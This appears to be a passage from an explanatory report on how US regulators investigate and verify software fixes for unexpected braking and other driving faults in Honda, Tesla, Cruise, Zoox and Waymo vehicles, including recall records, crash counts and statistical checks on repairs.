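The update is for 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords, the same model years as in the lawsuit. The match may only mean that those cars share a generation of hardware. NHTSA's investigation runs to model year 2022, but the update doesn't cover the owner whose 2021 Accord brakes under two bridges.

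### What a product update leaves out

Honda called the campaign a product update, not a recall. The two can feel the same to a driver who takes the car to a dealer, but they differ in what the company must do and what people outside the company can find out.

| | Safety recall | Product update |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company accept that a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard exists? | Yes | No |
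| Does it publish a report on the cause and history? | Yes, the law requires it | No |
| Does it write to owners? | Yes, the law requires it | If it chooses to |
| Does it regularly tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired? | Yes | No |
| Do owners see unfinished repairs in NHTSA's online recall search? | Yes | No |

Honda planned to notify owners starting in late August 2026. The bulletin is public only because manufacturers must give NHTSA copies of the bulletins they send to dealers.

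A company has to explain much more when it issues a recall, as one from the previous year shows. In November 2025, American Honda told dealers in *Safety Recall* (2025) to update software in 2023 to 2025 Accord Hybrids, some of which could lose power while driving. Honda disclosed that a supplier had misunderstood a component's specifications, so the software treated communication errors as a processor fault. It counted 832 warranty claims and knew of no injuries. Honda has not published a cause or a count of warranty claims for the phantom braking, which has led to 93 reports of injury incidents.

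Losing power on a motorway may well be more dangerous than a moment of false braking, and a processor that resets by mistake is plainly malfunctioning. But cars can also be recalled for breaking a federal standard. In July 2024, NHTSA acknowledged Honda's recall of 2024 CR-Vs over missing tyre information (*Missing Tire Information/FMVSS 139*, 2024). A federal standard requires that information, so nobody had to prove that omitting it was an unreasonable risk. No federal limit on false braking is in force yet, so NHTSA has to justify a recall with evidence of harm.

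Other companies took this approach before Honda. Nissan used a service campaign for the Rogue, and Tesla changed its software in early 2022 without a recall. If NHTSA decides that the braking in Honda's cars is a safety defect, Honda will still have to file a recall, as Tesla did after repairing FSD Beta 10.3.

Without a recall, it will also be hard to know how many cars have the update. Tesla sent its correction over the air and reported that every affected car had installed it within three weeks. Honda owners have to visit a dealer, who reprograms the car. The cars are six to nine years old, and many have probably changed hands, so some current owners may never see the letter.

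### The Insight and the Passport

NHTSA's other Honda investigation, into the Insight hybrid saloon and the Passport SUV, has followed much the same course. The agency opened preliminary evaluation PE24-008 in March 2024, covering an estimated 250,712 vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25-002, on 17 January 2025. Adding the 2023 Passport raised the total to 295,125.

Complaints to NHTSA had grown from 46 to 106 in those ten months. Honda reported 412, and the combined total without duplicates was 475. That means Honda had records of at least 369 vehicles that the agency hadn't heard about from owners. At most 43 of NHTSA's complaints were also in Honda's records, so neither the agency nor Honda could have measured the problem from its own data. Tesla, by contrast, seems to have known about most of the complaints in NHTSA's file.

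Three of the reports alleged a crash. NHTSA's table lists three injury incidents, but the text below it lists two. Honda again suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, and owners again said that dealers had called the braking normal or failed to reproduce it.

Both engineering analyses were probably still open in early December 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or published a closing document for either. In April, CarBuzz described the Accord and CR-V investigation as ongoing. By December, the Accord and CR-V analysis had lasted almost 32 months, and the Insight and Passport analysis had lasted more than 22. The target is 18 months.

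NHTSA could check the July update by comparing cars with and without it, as it could have done for Tesla's updates. It could compare the 2018 to 2020 models with the 2021 and 2022 Accords, which the update doesn't cover. The agency would need the cars' stored braking data and Honda's records of which cars have the update and when they got it.

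## Cruise and Zoox robotaxis, where the company's logs supplied the evidence

Robotaxi companies can usually replay a braking event because they own their cars and keep logs of what the sensors detected, what the software predicted and when it braked. Honda owners and dealers could not replay the braking they argued about. NHTSA investigated hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon. Both companies fixed their software before filing a recall and doubted that a recall was necessary.

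### Three crashes and no complaints

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of Cruise, PE22-014, on 12 December 2022. It had three crash reports that Cruise had filed under the Standing General Order and no owner complaints, as expected given that Cruise never sold its cars. In each crash, a Cruise car with a safety driver aboard braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind, and that road user ran into it. The crashes injured two people. NHTSA estimated that the case covered 242 cars.

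NHTSA was also investigating Cruise cars without safety drivers that stopped in traffic and stayed there. Some had passengers inside, and some were in the way of emergency vehicles. The agency learned of the stoppages from Cruise, the media and two San Francisco transport agencies, but did not know how many there had been. It later reviewed the data and found no crashes or injuries from the stoppages.

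Crash reports therefore alerted NHTSA to the braking, but it needed other sources for the stoppages. It also needed them for a separate investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. When NHTSA opened that case, it knew of four relevant incidents, two of which it had found in videos on public websites. A company may have detailed logs of such events, but the regulator has to know what to ask for.

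### Searching the logs for hard braking

In a letter, NHTSA asked Cruise to report by 28 February 2023 how often its software had braked at more than 0.4 g between June 2021 and December 2022. A car braking steadily at 0.4 g from 30 mph stops in about 3.4 seconds and 23 metres. NHTSA asked for monthly totals for each car, with and without a safety driver, and the miles driven in the same months.

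A search like this finds events that nobody noticed or reported. Combined with the mileage, it also gives a rate, which NHTSA could not get from owner complaints. But the threshold measures only how hard the car braked, so the search also counts stops for real hazards, such as a child running into the road. It misses gentle phantom braking, such as the milder slowdowns Tesla drivers reported.

NHTSA therefore also asked about a narrower group of events, in which the car braked that hard at least partly because of a road user who was not ahead of it. Braking seldom helps a car avoid someone approaching from behind, so these events were more likely to be mistakes.

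For each such event in 2022, NHTSA asked Cruise for video, the software's predicted paths for other road users, and its confidence in those predictions, starting 30 seconds before the event. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the software had failed to detect a cyclist correctly or had detected the cyclist but predicted the wrong path. NHTSA also asked how Cruise had searched for the events, which would help show whether the search had missed any.

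NHTSA had counted 7,632 hard-braking events by the time it closed the case, but they were selected by thresholds "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total is not a count of phantom braking. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* called them "reports of hard braking", but 7,626 came from Cruise's data, and most would never have led anyone to file a report. NHTSA didn't publish the mileage or the number of events in the narrower group, so the public can't work out how often Cruise's cars braked without good reason.

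NHTSA linked ten crashes to the braking. Four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury. The agency reached its total of 7,632 by combining Cruise's 7,626 events with ten crash reports and removing duplicates, so there were only four duplicates. The other six crashes may have been missing from the hard-braking data because the cars braked below the threshold or the crashes fell outside the period searched. However, NHTSA's table isn't entirely consistent, since it also lists all ten crashes in the column for information from Cruise.

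The agency also collected information from five other automated-vehicle operators. Comparing companies could provide the kind of limit that the Honda dispute lacked. If Cruise's cars braked for people behind them far more often per mile than other robotaxis in similar traffic, Cruise would struggle to argue that the braking was unavoidable. The comparison would be less useful if every operator had the same fault, or if some drove mostly on quieter roads. NHTSA did not name the five operators or publish the results.

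### Three causes in one recall

In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the company described three ways in which its software could brake unexpectedly when someone was close behind.

The software could predict the wrong path for the person behind, for example by expecting a cyclist who was about to pass the car to ride into it. Braking in response could turn a harmless pass into a crash. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second and a motorcycle 20 metres behind is closing at 10 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the rider has 2 seconds to steer around the car. If the car brakes at 0.4 g, the rider has about 1.5 seconds, and any collision would be at a relative speed of 16 metres per second instead of 10.

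The sensors could also become less precise when the other road user was very close, though Cruise didn't explain why. Small errors matter more at short range. Misjudging a cyclist's position by half a metre makes little difference at 30 metres, but could make the software predict a collision when the cyclist is one metre away.

Finally, the software could misjudge a risk ahead of the car that was unrelated to the person behind it. Of the three causes, this is the closest to what Tesla and Honda owners describe. NHTSA's opening document mentioned only cars reacting to someone behind them, so this cause probably emerged during the investigation.

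These explanations are more specific than anything Honda or Tesla has published about its phantom braking, apart from Tesla's account of version 10.3. But Cruise did not say how many crashes each problem had caused, or whether a neural network, a written rule or a sensor was responsible. It described the repair as improvements to "perception, prediction, and planning", which covers most of the software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the version on NHTSA's standard form, lists the cause as "NR", for not reported.

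Cruise and NHTSA also counted the crashes differently. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that "may be related" to the braking, while NHTSA determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten. Cruise had reported all ten, so the disagreement is probably about what caused them. NHTSA published the ten report numbers, but Cruise did not say which eight it had counted. Even with detailed logs, someone has to judge whether a crash would have happened without the braking.

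### Cruise's comparison with human drivers

Cruise argued that its rate of unexpected braking was "very low and much lower than a human driver". It presented supporting data to NHTSA in February 2024 but did not include the figures in its recall report. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, the company said it disagreed that a recall was needed but had agreed to one to resolve the investigation.

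The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make the roads safer. If a robotaxi replaces a human driver who would have caused more rear-end crashes, other road users benefit even if the robotaxi sometimes brakes for no reason.

But Cruise's claim is persuasive only if it used the same definition of "unexpected" for robotaxis and human drivers, and it may not have. Records from human-driven cars can show how hard the driver braked, but usually not whether the driver had a good reason. Suppose human drivers brake hard 20 times in 10,000 miles, once unnecessarily, while a robotaxi brakes hard five times over the same distance, twice unnecessarily. The robotaxi brakes hard a quarter as often, but unnecessarily twice as often.

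Even a fair comparison would leave out how surprising the braking is. A motorcyclist about to overtake a car can often guess from traffic lights or a queue ahead when its driver will brake, but has no such clue if the car brakes because of the motorcycle itself. In its later letter to Zoox, NHTSA said the risk was particularly acute for people behind the car who could not reasonably anticipate the braking.

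A low rate also doesn't excuse a fault that a company knows about and can fix. All 1,194 cars in Cruise's US fleet had the affected software, and Cruise had already changed it. A better test for the recall is whether the old software created an unreasonable risk, and ten crashes in a fleet of that size are substantial evidence that it did.

### Recalling software that Cruise had already replaced

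Cruise had updated its software throughout 2023. It halted all driving that October, after another vehicle hit a pedestrian and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her 20 feet. It made further updates during the pause and resumed driving in May 2024 with safety drivers aboard. On 17 July NHTSA asked it to file a recall based on the updates it had already made. Cruise decided to do so on 5 August and filed the report four days later.

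NHTSA closed the investigation on 20 August, citing the recall and Cruise's data showing improvement. Hard-braking data can be good evidence that a repair worked because the events are common. If the 7,632 events happened over the 19 months in NHTSA's letter, there were about 400 a month, and Cruise would notice a drop to 200 almost immediately. Cruise's eight collisions happened about once every three or four months, so a company relying on crashes alone might need years to notice the same improvement.

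The total could also fall because the software had become less willing to brake for real hazards, and NHTSA published no check on that.

When Cruise presented its data on 29 February 2024, its cars had been off the road for four months, so any improvement it had measured in traffic must have come from updates before the pause. Cruise could test later updates in simulation, but they had only about three months on the road before NHTSA closed the case.

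All of this evidence came from Cruise, which the California Public Utilities Commission had given its maximum penalty, $112,500, for not promptly providing complete information about the October crash. NHTSA had asked for Cruise's underlying logs and search methods, which would have made it harder for the company to select favourable data. The agency has not said whether it repeated Cruise's analysis.

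### Two Zoox crashes with different causes

On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who had accelerated, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and moved from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

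Both cars were Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had fitted with its driving system, and both had safety drivers. According to NHTSA, the riders had minor injuries.

To either motorcyclist, the car would have seemed to brake for no reason. Zoox traced the crashes to two different faults. According to Shepardson and Sophia (2025), a Reuters report on the recall, the first could occur when a light had just turned green and the software responded too cautiously to a real cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The second could occur when a cyclist or motorcyclist approached quickly from behind and the software wrongly expected a crash.

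A single fix might not have worked for both problems. Zoox could improve its predictions for riders behind the car without affecting how it treated cyclists ahead. Making the car less cautious near a crosswalk is riskier, because a cyclist might still ride in front of it. NHTSA's investigation covered behaviour around crosswalks, but the agency published no findings on whether the new software remained cautious enough.

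NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24-015, on 10 May. In *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), it again set the threshold at 0.4 g and asked for data from June 2021 onwards, which would allow a direct comparison with Cruise. This time, however, it asked for detailed accounts only of events in which the car had touched another road user, so it would learn about near misses mainly from monthly totals.

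NHTSA eventually linked four collisions to the braking, all involving vulnerable road users. Three caused injuries, and NHTSA had crash reports for those. The fourth was not reportable under the Standing General Order. The agency didn't explain why, but light contact that caused no injury or damage would not have to be reported. NHTSA apparently learned of the fourth collision only by asking Zoox for its records.

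NHTSA may also have had the report on the third injury crash for some time. Its number is much lower than those of the reports on the two April crashes, which suggests that Zoox filed it earlier. NHTSA did not mention the report when it opened the case. The crash may have looked isolated until the two in April suggested a pattern.

### Repaired in November, recalled in March

Zoox gave NHTSA a detailed chronology of its response.

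| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | A motorcycle hits a Zoox car in Las Vegas |
| 25 April 2024 | Zoox reports the crash and takes interim containment measures |
| 28 April 2024 | A motorcycle hits a Zoox car in San Francisco |
| 29 April 2024 | Zoox reports the second crash and takes further measures |
| 10 May 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 12 July 2024 | Zoox answers NHTSA's information request |
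| 30 July 2024 | Zoox releases new software to its test cars with safety drivers |
| 7 November 2024 | Zoox releases new software to its driverless robotaxis |
| 6 March 2025 | Zoox's safety committee decides to file a recall |
| 13 March 2025 | Zoox files the recall report |
| 31 March 2025 | NHTSA closes the investigation |

Zoox did not describe the containment measures in its chronology. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) quoted the company as saying its response included "operational mitigations" for the robotaxis and extra training for safety drivers and remote operators. Such measures can reduce the risk while engineers work on the software, but Zoox needed more than six months to repair every vehicle.

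Zoox issued the recall 126 days after that repair. In the meantime, it had argued that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. It said it filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position" and to promote transparency. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), the agency's acknowledgement of the recall, lists 258 affected units, all of which had the new software by then.

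Zoox met the five-day filing deadline, which ran from its decision on 6 March, but the rule did not require it to decide sooner. Cruise had also replaced its software months before filing. Both recalls mainly served to explain publicly a repair that might otherwise have remained private, as Tesla's early 2022 updates did. Unlike the Tesla case, both robotaxi cases involved injuries, which probably strengthened NHTSA's position.

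Zoox told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred after 28 April 2024. It could check this by searching its logs for unnecessary braking that had not led to a crash. The absence of crashes alone would be weak evidence. If all four collisions happened within the 17 months for which NHTSA requested incident details, an unrepaired fleet driving at the same pace would be expected to have about two more by mid-February 2025, with about an 11% chance of having none. Zoox was expanding its testing, which makes the absence of crashes more convincing. NHTSA accepted the company's data as evidence of a "resolution" but did not publish the data.

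### How Zoox turned single events into recalls

Zoox filed its next four recalls much sooner after the events that prompted them, and it did not argue in those reports that the problem was too minor for a recall. The four recalls show how a company can use its logs to investigate a fault after a single event, although none of them was about phantom braking.

| Recall | Event that prompted it | Days until every affected vehicle in use had the fix | Days until Zoox filed the recall |
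|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-019 | Crash on 24 April 2024 | 197 | 323 |
| 25E-029 | Crash on 8 April 2025 | 9 | 17 |
| 25E-037 | Fallen scooter rider on 8 May 2025 | 13 | 14 |
| 25E-090 | Wide turn on 26 August 2025 | 115 | 118 |
| 26E-044 | Heavy smoke on 20 June 2026 | 25 | 18 |

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a crash between an empty robotaxi and a passenger car in Las Vegas. The fault could occur when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The software predicted with too much confidence that the car would keep moving, and planned the robotaxi's path on that prediction. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the car, according to Carrier Management.

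Zoox paused its driverless service to investigate. Within two days, it had found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, so it resumed service in areas with lower speed limits. The next day it confirmed the cause and began testing an update, both in simulation and in cars with safety drivers. All its vehicles on public roads had the update by 17 April. The form is dated 1 May, but the table uses 25 April, the date that NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025) gives for Zoox's report.

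This was possible because Zoox could rerun the event while changing one condition at a time. Honda's dealers had no comparable way to test a complaint. Zoox could also take every driverless car off the road without asking thousands of owners to stop driving.

A month later, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that the software could lose track of a person lying next to a stopped or very slow car. Zoox had to report the event because of the original collision, which caused minor injuries. If the rider had fallen without hitting the car, the same fault could have occurred with no crash to report.

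The third of these recalls began without a collision. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then monitored its field data and by 5 December had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The company had judged the car's behaviour in these cases to be wrong, unlike the thousands of braking events in the Cruise case.

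The search also found several causes. Some cars had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, some had responded to unexpected changes of route, and others had moved clumsily to avoid blocking an intersection. Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November, 73 days after the first event, and a fuller one on 19 December. It reported no pause in service during that time, so the cars apparently kept driving while it looked for more examples. That gave Zoox better evidence about the causes but exposed other road users to a known problem.

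In June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire, then braked hard while trying to steer away. There was no crash. A search for hard braking might have found this event, even though the software's mistake came earlier, when it failed to detect the smoke and respond to it. Zoox reviewed its records for similar events and found none.

An unusual condition of a federal exemption programme required Zoox to report the smoke event to NHTSA even though nobody had crashed, and Zoox did so within five days. It had applied for an exemption in June 2025, after NHTSA inspected its purpose-built robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, and found several apparent breaches of federal standards.

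Zoox filed the first version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) on 8 July, a week before it had a software fix, and relied on interim measures to keep its cars away from active fires. It updated the report on 16 July to say it had released the new software on 15 July. Zoox left the cause field blank in both versions.

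## Recalls whose repair came into doubt, at Tesla and Waymo

NHTSA closed the Cruise and Zoox investigations after accepting the companies' own data, and it closed Tesla's phantom-braking case partly because complaints had nearly stopped. In two other cases, the agency doubted a repair enough to open a recall query to check it. Tesla's repair was meant to stop drivers from misusing Autopilot, and the repair by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was meant to stop its cars from driving past school buses while children got on and off. Neither fault was phantom braking, but both cases show how hard it is to confirm that new software has changed a behaviour.

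### Five changes to Autopilot

Autopilot combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, and the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had been investigating it since 2021. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the NHTSA document that opened the recall query, reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Many more crashes had caused serious injuries.

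NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered an estimated 2,031,220 cars, and acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the five parts of the recall's update.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
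| A driver nudges the wheel, which cancels the steering but leaves cruise control on, and doesn't notice | An optional setting that makes the nudge cancel both, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in those first moments |
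| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Anyone can see on the screen that the text is larger, but the change helps only if drivers respond to it. The recall was meant to change how drivers behaved, so Tesla could install the update in every car and still not prevent any crashes.

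### Twenty crashes in updated cars

When NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 on 25 April 2024, it had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It knew of them mainly from reports under the Standing General Order. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery surface, and five followed an accidental steering override. The agency had seen all three types of crash before the recall.

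The number of crashes alone can't show whether the update worked, because NHTSA didn't say how far the updated cars had driven. If cars had 40 such crashes over the same distance before the recall, the update might have halved the number, but if they had 20, it might have done nothing.

NHTSA had better evidence from its own test centre. With the camera covered, testers could not identify any difference between the old and new software in how the driver warnings began. The comparison isolates the effect of the software well, but the update could still have improved the warnings when the camera had a clear view.

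The agency also questioned how much of the remedy drivers were using. On cars already on the road, the setting for accidental steering overrides was off by default, and drivers had to turn it on in a menu. NHTSA confirmed in tests that they could turn it off again, even while driving. A car could therefore count as repaired but still behave as before when its driver nudged the wheel.

Tesla also kept changing the software. It adjusted how sensitively the car monitored drivers after they switched Autopilot on, and over what period. It released updates outside the recall to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes and crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which tyres lose grip on a film of water. NHTSA asked why those updates weren't part of the recall. The updates make the recall harder to evaluate, because a fall in loss-of-control crashes might be due to the hydroplaning update.

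### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to calculate crash rates. It requested the miles driven with and without Autopilot, by month from January 2021 until the recall and by week afterwards. For the later period, it also requested separate totals for Autopilot miles in cars with and without the update.

NHTSA could then compare updated and unupdated cars in the same week. It never published such a comparison for Tesla's phantom-braking updates. The result could still be misleading, because owners who install updates promptly may also drive more carefully. And if nearly everyone installed the update within a few weeks, unupdated cars would cover too few miles for a useful comparison.

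NHTSA asked for weekly counts of the warnings that tell drivers to put their hands on the wheel. These counts are harder to interpret, because more warnings could mean that the system had become stricter or that drivers were paying less attention.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had calculated the percentage of relevant crashes that each part of the remedy would prevent. For the updates outside the recall, it asked for both the expected and the actual reduction. If Tesla had predicted a 40% reduction, for example, and achieved 5%, the repair would be hard to call a success. Without a prediction, Tesla could present almost any reduction as proof that the update worked.

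Tesla's answers are not public. On 27 August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave the company until 4 September to submit attachments about the other updates. No closing notice appears to have followed, so the query was probably still open in early December 2026, more than 31 months after it began, compared with a target of eight months.

### How people noticed Waymo's cars passing school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while children were getting off. The local television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

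The car hit nobody, so Waymo did not have to report the event under the Standing General Order. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25-013 on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which cited one media report and no complaints. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

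A school district in Austin, Texas, soon supplied many more examples from its bus cameras, which record vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. In a letter, the district told Waymo of 19 illegal passes and asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited the letter in an email asking Waymo whether it had suspended service at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall.

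These cameras work well for finding AI failures, even though they record any driver who passes illegally. Each recording shows whether the stop arm was out, and the cameras don't depend on a passenger complaining or a company searching its logs.

In its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September and said it had found the event by monitoring its cars. The Atlanta incident happened that day, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA described one that stopped, so these may be different events. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses and found the fault. It isn't clear how much the video and NHTSA's investigation prompted that work.

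### A new prediction method and an old rule

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This design began causing the illegal passes only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

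On 30 October, Waymo's safety staff decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular update. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo wrote that it had successfully validated the correction but didn't describe the tests.

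The repair took eight weeks from the first known event, compared with about two days for Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3. In its recall report, Waymo did not mention returning to an earlier version, although the behaviour had appeared only with the August release.

Engineers can inspect some repairs by reading the code. When Tesla disabled the rolling stop, they could read the change and check that no other part of the program still used the function. They would also need to test the car, but they would know what the change was supposed to do in every case.

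Retraining a neural network is different because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values, called weights, and none of them contains a rule about school buses that an engineer could read and correct. Training adjusts the weights together, so retraining on more examples of school buses also changes weights the network uses for city buses, fire engines and delivery vans. The network may then handle school buses better but make new mistakes elsewhere, which engineers call a regression. The only practical way to check for regressions is to retest the network across a wide range of situations, including those it handled well before.

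Retuning creates a similar problem. An engineer who sees that a braking threshold has changed from 1.8 seconds to 1.6 can't tell from the numbers which of the thousands of scenes on a car's route will now end differently.

Waymo's fault was a regression. The company changed how its software made predictions, and an existing feature that relied on those predictions began to misbehave. An engineer who reviewed only the code for yielding to buses might have found no changes. Waymo didn't say whether the new prediction method used a neural network, so the case is evidence about regressions in complex software generally.

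The repair needed wide testing for the same reason. A rule to stay stopped for an active school bus works only if the car recognises the bus and its signals, and a neural network usually handles that recognition. Waymo also had to avoid making the car wait too readily, because it could then block a fire engine, the kind of obstruction the original feature was meant to prevent.

### Violations after the update

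Five of the 19 passes in the Austin district's letter came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, much weaker than later violations, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November.

The district knew of 20 passes by December, when CBS News published *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had confirmed 24 by mid-January 2026. The public totals differ because people counted different things.

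| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Traffic citations it linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes reported in its letter to Waymo | 19 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta public schools | Illegal passes | 6 |
| NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district, as listed in November 2026 | 8 |
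| NHTSA | All incidents, as of November 2026 | Confidential |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but can't order a recall, opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). In March it published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of one of the later violations.

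At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three other vehicles passed it. The car then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash.

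This seems to be a different fault from the one Waymo described in its recall, though the danger to a child crossing the road was the same. The car stopped correctly and requested help, apparently because its software couldn't reliably identify what was ahead, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's correction to the software's priorities may have worked perfectly without preventing this failure.

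NHTSA had already considered this possibility. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked about the role of remote staff and requested video of any help they had given. Its definition of the behaviour under investigation also covered the January event, because any pass while the stop arm was extended counted, whatever the cause.

When the NTSB published its account of the January event, it had not determined a probable cause. It was still investigating the school-bus incidents in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on NHTSA's filing.

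### The query into Waymo's repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, RQ26-006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It would assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

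That finding shows the correction didn't end the behaviour, but the correction may have reduced it. The installation ended only eight weeks after the first known event, and the query came almost a year after that. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed 20 buses in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 32 weeks of school, most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly number would have fallen from 2.5 to less than one. NHTSA withheld the real totals, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

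Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reported. Eight months without a citation would be encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the car and the authorities acting on the recording. The first known event in Waymo's own recall report led to no citation. The number of passes Waymo had found in its logs since March would be a better measure.

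Waymo filed several other recalls in 2026, including one in the spring for software that could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy, and every affected vehicle had these interim changes by 20 April.

A restriction on where or when cars operate is easier to check than a change in how they drive. An outsider who knows nothing about the software could confirm that no Waymo cars were carrying passengers on a particular road during a storm. The Austin district had asked for such a restriction, and its staff could have checked whether Waymo complied. Waymo refused to suspend service, saying its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*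 (2025).

In June, Waymo recalled software that could drive cars into freeway construction zones at speed. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, the software could put a reasonable aim above a more important one.

At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane entries cast doubt on whether the June repair was complete, but they don't prove that it failed, because the cars may have entered the lanes for a different reason.

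### What a convincing check would need

An outside observer should be able to detect failures without relying on the company. Austin's bus cameras do this, and can also be used to check the company's monitoring. If the cameras recorded ten passes and Waymo's search of its logs had found only eight of them, the search would probably miss some passes in cities without cameras too. NHTSA could also stage encounters with a school bus at its test centre and run the old and new software through the same scenes. That would compare the two versions directly, but only in the scenes the agency thought to include.

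The cameras record violations, but not how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions when the failure could have happened. Miles are a poor measure of these. At two million miles a week, Waymo's 12 citations work out to about one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for a better figure, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo may be the only party that can supply it, so a good check would combine the district's recordings with the company's count of encounters.

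If there are equal numbers of encounters before and after an update, even a small number of violations can help show whether the update worked. Suppose the cameras record 12 violations before the update and four after. If the update had made no difference, each of the 16 violations would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of four or fewer falling in the second would be about 4%. A drop from 12 to eight would be much less convincing, because a result at least that favourable would happen by chance about 25% of the time.

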